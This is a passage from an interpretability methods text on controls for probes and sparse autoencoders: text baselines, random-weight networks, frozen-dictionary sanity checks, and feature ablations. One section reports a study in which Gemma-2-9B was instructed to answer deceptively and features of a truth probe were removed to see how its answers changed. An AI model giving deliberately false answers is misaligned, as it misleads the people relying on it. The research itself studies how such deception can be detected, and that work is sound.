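A text baseline can also miss the relevant cue. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks was to distinguish ChatGPT's writing from people's. A single feature scored 0.82, where 0.5 is chance, but it fired mainly on punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often ended in a space. A bag-of-words baseline that discarded punctuation and spaces would miss this difference and score too low, making the probe look better than it was. The baseline should include the final token as a separate input.

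Changing the wording can also expose a textual cue. In another task, a feature that detected the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English prompts and 0.64 on the same prompts translated into French. It fired on the English phrase but not its French equivalent, so a search for the English words would have explained its success.

Shuffling the labels breaks their link to both the text and the activations. The probe and a text-only predictor then both fall to their marginal baselines, so the shuffle doesn't show whether the activations added anything beyond the text. Testing that requires a text baseline with the same training examples, cutoff and tuning as the probe. Conditional probing can then measure how much the activations add.

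### What an untrained network predicts

Even a network with random weights gives different tokens different vectors and mixes information from earlier tokens into each position. A probe may be able to use this information even though the network has learned nothing.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) tested this on OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code. Its linear probes classified whether a piece of Python such as "for" was acting as code or only appeared in, for example, a comment or a name. Each test set contained code patterns absent from the training set, which also guards against copies of training examples. The table gives the median accuracy across 164 Python constructs for probes on the residual stream.

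| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.653 |
| After 4.19 billion training tokens | 0.998 |
| At the end of training | 0.999 |

Controls with shuffled labels scored 0.50. Residual-stream probes scored 0.498 above chance on the trained network and 0.153 above chance on the untrained one, or about 31 percent as much. Probes on the untrained network's neurons did better than its residual-stream probes, with a median of 0.802 on a smaller set of 31 constructs. Training therefore accounts for most of the residual-stream result, but a comparison with shuffled labels alone would have made all of it appear to come from training.

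Autoencoders can find interpretable features in random networks too. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared trained Pythia models with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained an autoencoder on each network's activations, had a language model describe the features, and scored each description by how well a language model could use it to tell which tokens activated the feature. In the larger models, trained and random networks had similar scores. The scores fell to near chance when every occurrence of a token received a new random vector, which suggests that the random networks' features depended on consistent token identities.

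The scores did not reflect a difference between the features. In the random networks, each feature tended to fire on one or a few distinct tokens at every layer, while features in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens. A probe might predict a random network's features well by identifying tokens alone, so a researcher should repeat the whole feature-prediction task on a random network with its own autoencoder. Because firing rates will differ between the two dictionaries, the comparison should use skill or the share of log loss removed, not raw recall.

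The dictionary needs its own random control. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged but froze parts of the autoencoder at random values. With a frozen encoder, a random direction largely determines which texts activate each feature, and training adjusts only the threshold and the decoder. With a frozen decoder, the dictionary's directions are random, but the encoder still learns when to use them.

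For concepts such as sentiment and programming language, they then measured how accurately the single best feature detected each one. In one comparison, the ordinary autoencoder and the frozen decoder both scored 0.70, and the frozen encoder scored 0.65, where chance is 0.50. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. A multi-label probe doesn't pick the best feature, so this explanation doesn't apply to it directly. But if it predicted frozen-encoder features as well as learned ones, its success would show that it can predict arbitrary directions in the activations, and would not be evidence that the learned features are special.

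Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When the features' frequencies varied widely, three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. Residual recall excludes the most frequent features, so the ones that remain may be those that correspond least well to anything in the model.

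A label shuffle can't replace these controls because it removes the relationship between labels and activations in both trained and untrained networks. It therefore can't show whether training produced that relationship.

### Whether the model uses the information

Information can be present in the activations without affecting what the model writes. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and observe the output. Tiwari and colleagues did this with their probe for true statements in Gemma-2-9B. They instructed the model to answer deceptively, presented factual statements and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". They then removed a set of features $F$ from the activation vector $h$ at layer 20,

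$$\tilde h = h - \sum_{i \in F} f_i d_i$$

where $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $d_i$ is its direction in the dictionary, and let the model finish its computation.

They compared three sets of features of equal size. The first contained features that ranked highly both for alignment with the probe and for estimated influence on the answer. The second contained features that ranked highly only for alignment, and the third was random. Removing the first set changed 13 percent of answers when it had 16 features and 27 percent when it had 54. Removing the second set changed about 6 percent, and removing the random set changed about 1 percent. Every answer was still a valid "True" or "False", so the changes did not come from a breakdown in the model's output.

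The gap was smaller when they ranked the features on one half of the data and removed them on the other. The figures were then 12.2 percent for the first set, 8.5 percent for the second and 1.0 percent for the random one. The random set is also a weak control, because most randomly chosen features are probably inactive on a given statement and so contribute nothing to the sum. Random features with similar average activations would be a fairer comparison.

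Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18.1 percent of answers, so these results do not show that the probe as a whole reads unused information. Removing 16 features chosen by their actual contribution to the probe's score changed 17.6 percent, compared with 6.1 percent for the 16 features best aligned with the probe. A large probe weight therefore does not show that a feature is important, since a well-aligned feature may rarely be active.

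Marginal effects can also influence the result of an ablation. In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Part of this imbalance arises because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements, but the removal still changed 12 percent of the "True" answers and only 4 percent of the "False" ones. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the features carry evidence for "True". But a feature that pushed every answer towards "True" by the same amount could produce a similar pattern without carrying any information about the particular statement. Replacing each feature's activation with its average over the dataset, instead of with zero, would remove only the part that varies with the input.

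Wilam gives evidence that a model can start to rely on information later than a probe can decode it. For each of 16 Python constructs, he switched off the 5 percent of neurons that responded most to it and measured how much worse the model predicted tokens that the grammar determines. After 4.19 billion training tokens, this raised the loss by a median of 0.06 nats more than switching off random neurons did, although median probe accuracy was already 0.998. By the end of training, the extra loss was 0.40 nats, while probe accuracy had barely changed. He chose the neurons without using the probe, so the comparison is indirect, but the result is hard to reconcile with treating probe accuracy as a measure of use.

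A failed intervention is harder to interpret. Jia and Mu tried to change how a model responded to an inserted error by adding a probe's direction to its activations at various strengths. This had no more effect than adding random directions. With eight directions at once, the most effective setting changed 14 of 57 cases in which the model had followed the error. The model may not use these directions, or it may use them in a way that adding a fixed vector can't reproduce.

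A successful intervention also doesn't establish that the dictionary's individual features are the units that the model uses. In one test by Korznikov and colleagues, an edit to the features for "Paris" should make the model place the city in Japan without changing its other properties. Autoencoders whose directions had to stay near random starting points scored 0.73, about the same as the ordinary autoencoder's 0.72. That constraint was loose, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 still allows a learned component with 0.6 of the vector's length, and autoencoders with fully frozen parts scored lower, at 0.57 to 0.63.

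For a probe that predicts the next paragraph's features, the corresponding test is to change the information it reads at the paragraph break and let the model write. If the model uses that information, the predicted features should appear less often in the new paragraph than after an equally large change in a random direction, as in Jiang's comparison with 500 random directions. Shuffling labels doesn't change the model or its output, so it can't show whether the model uses what the probe reads.
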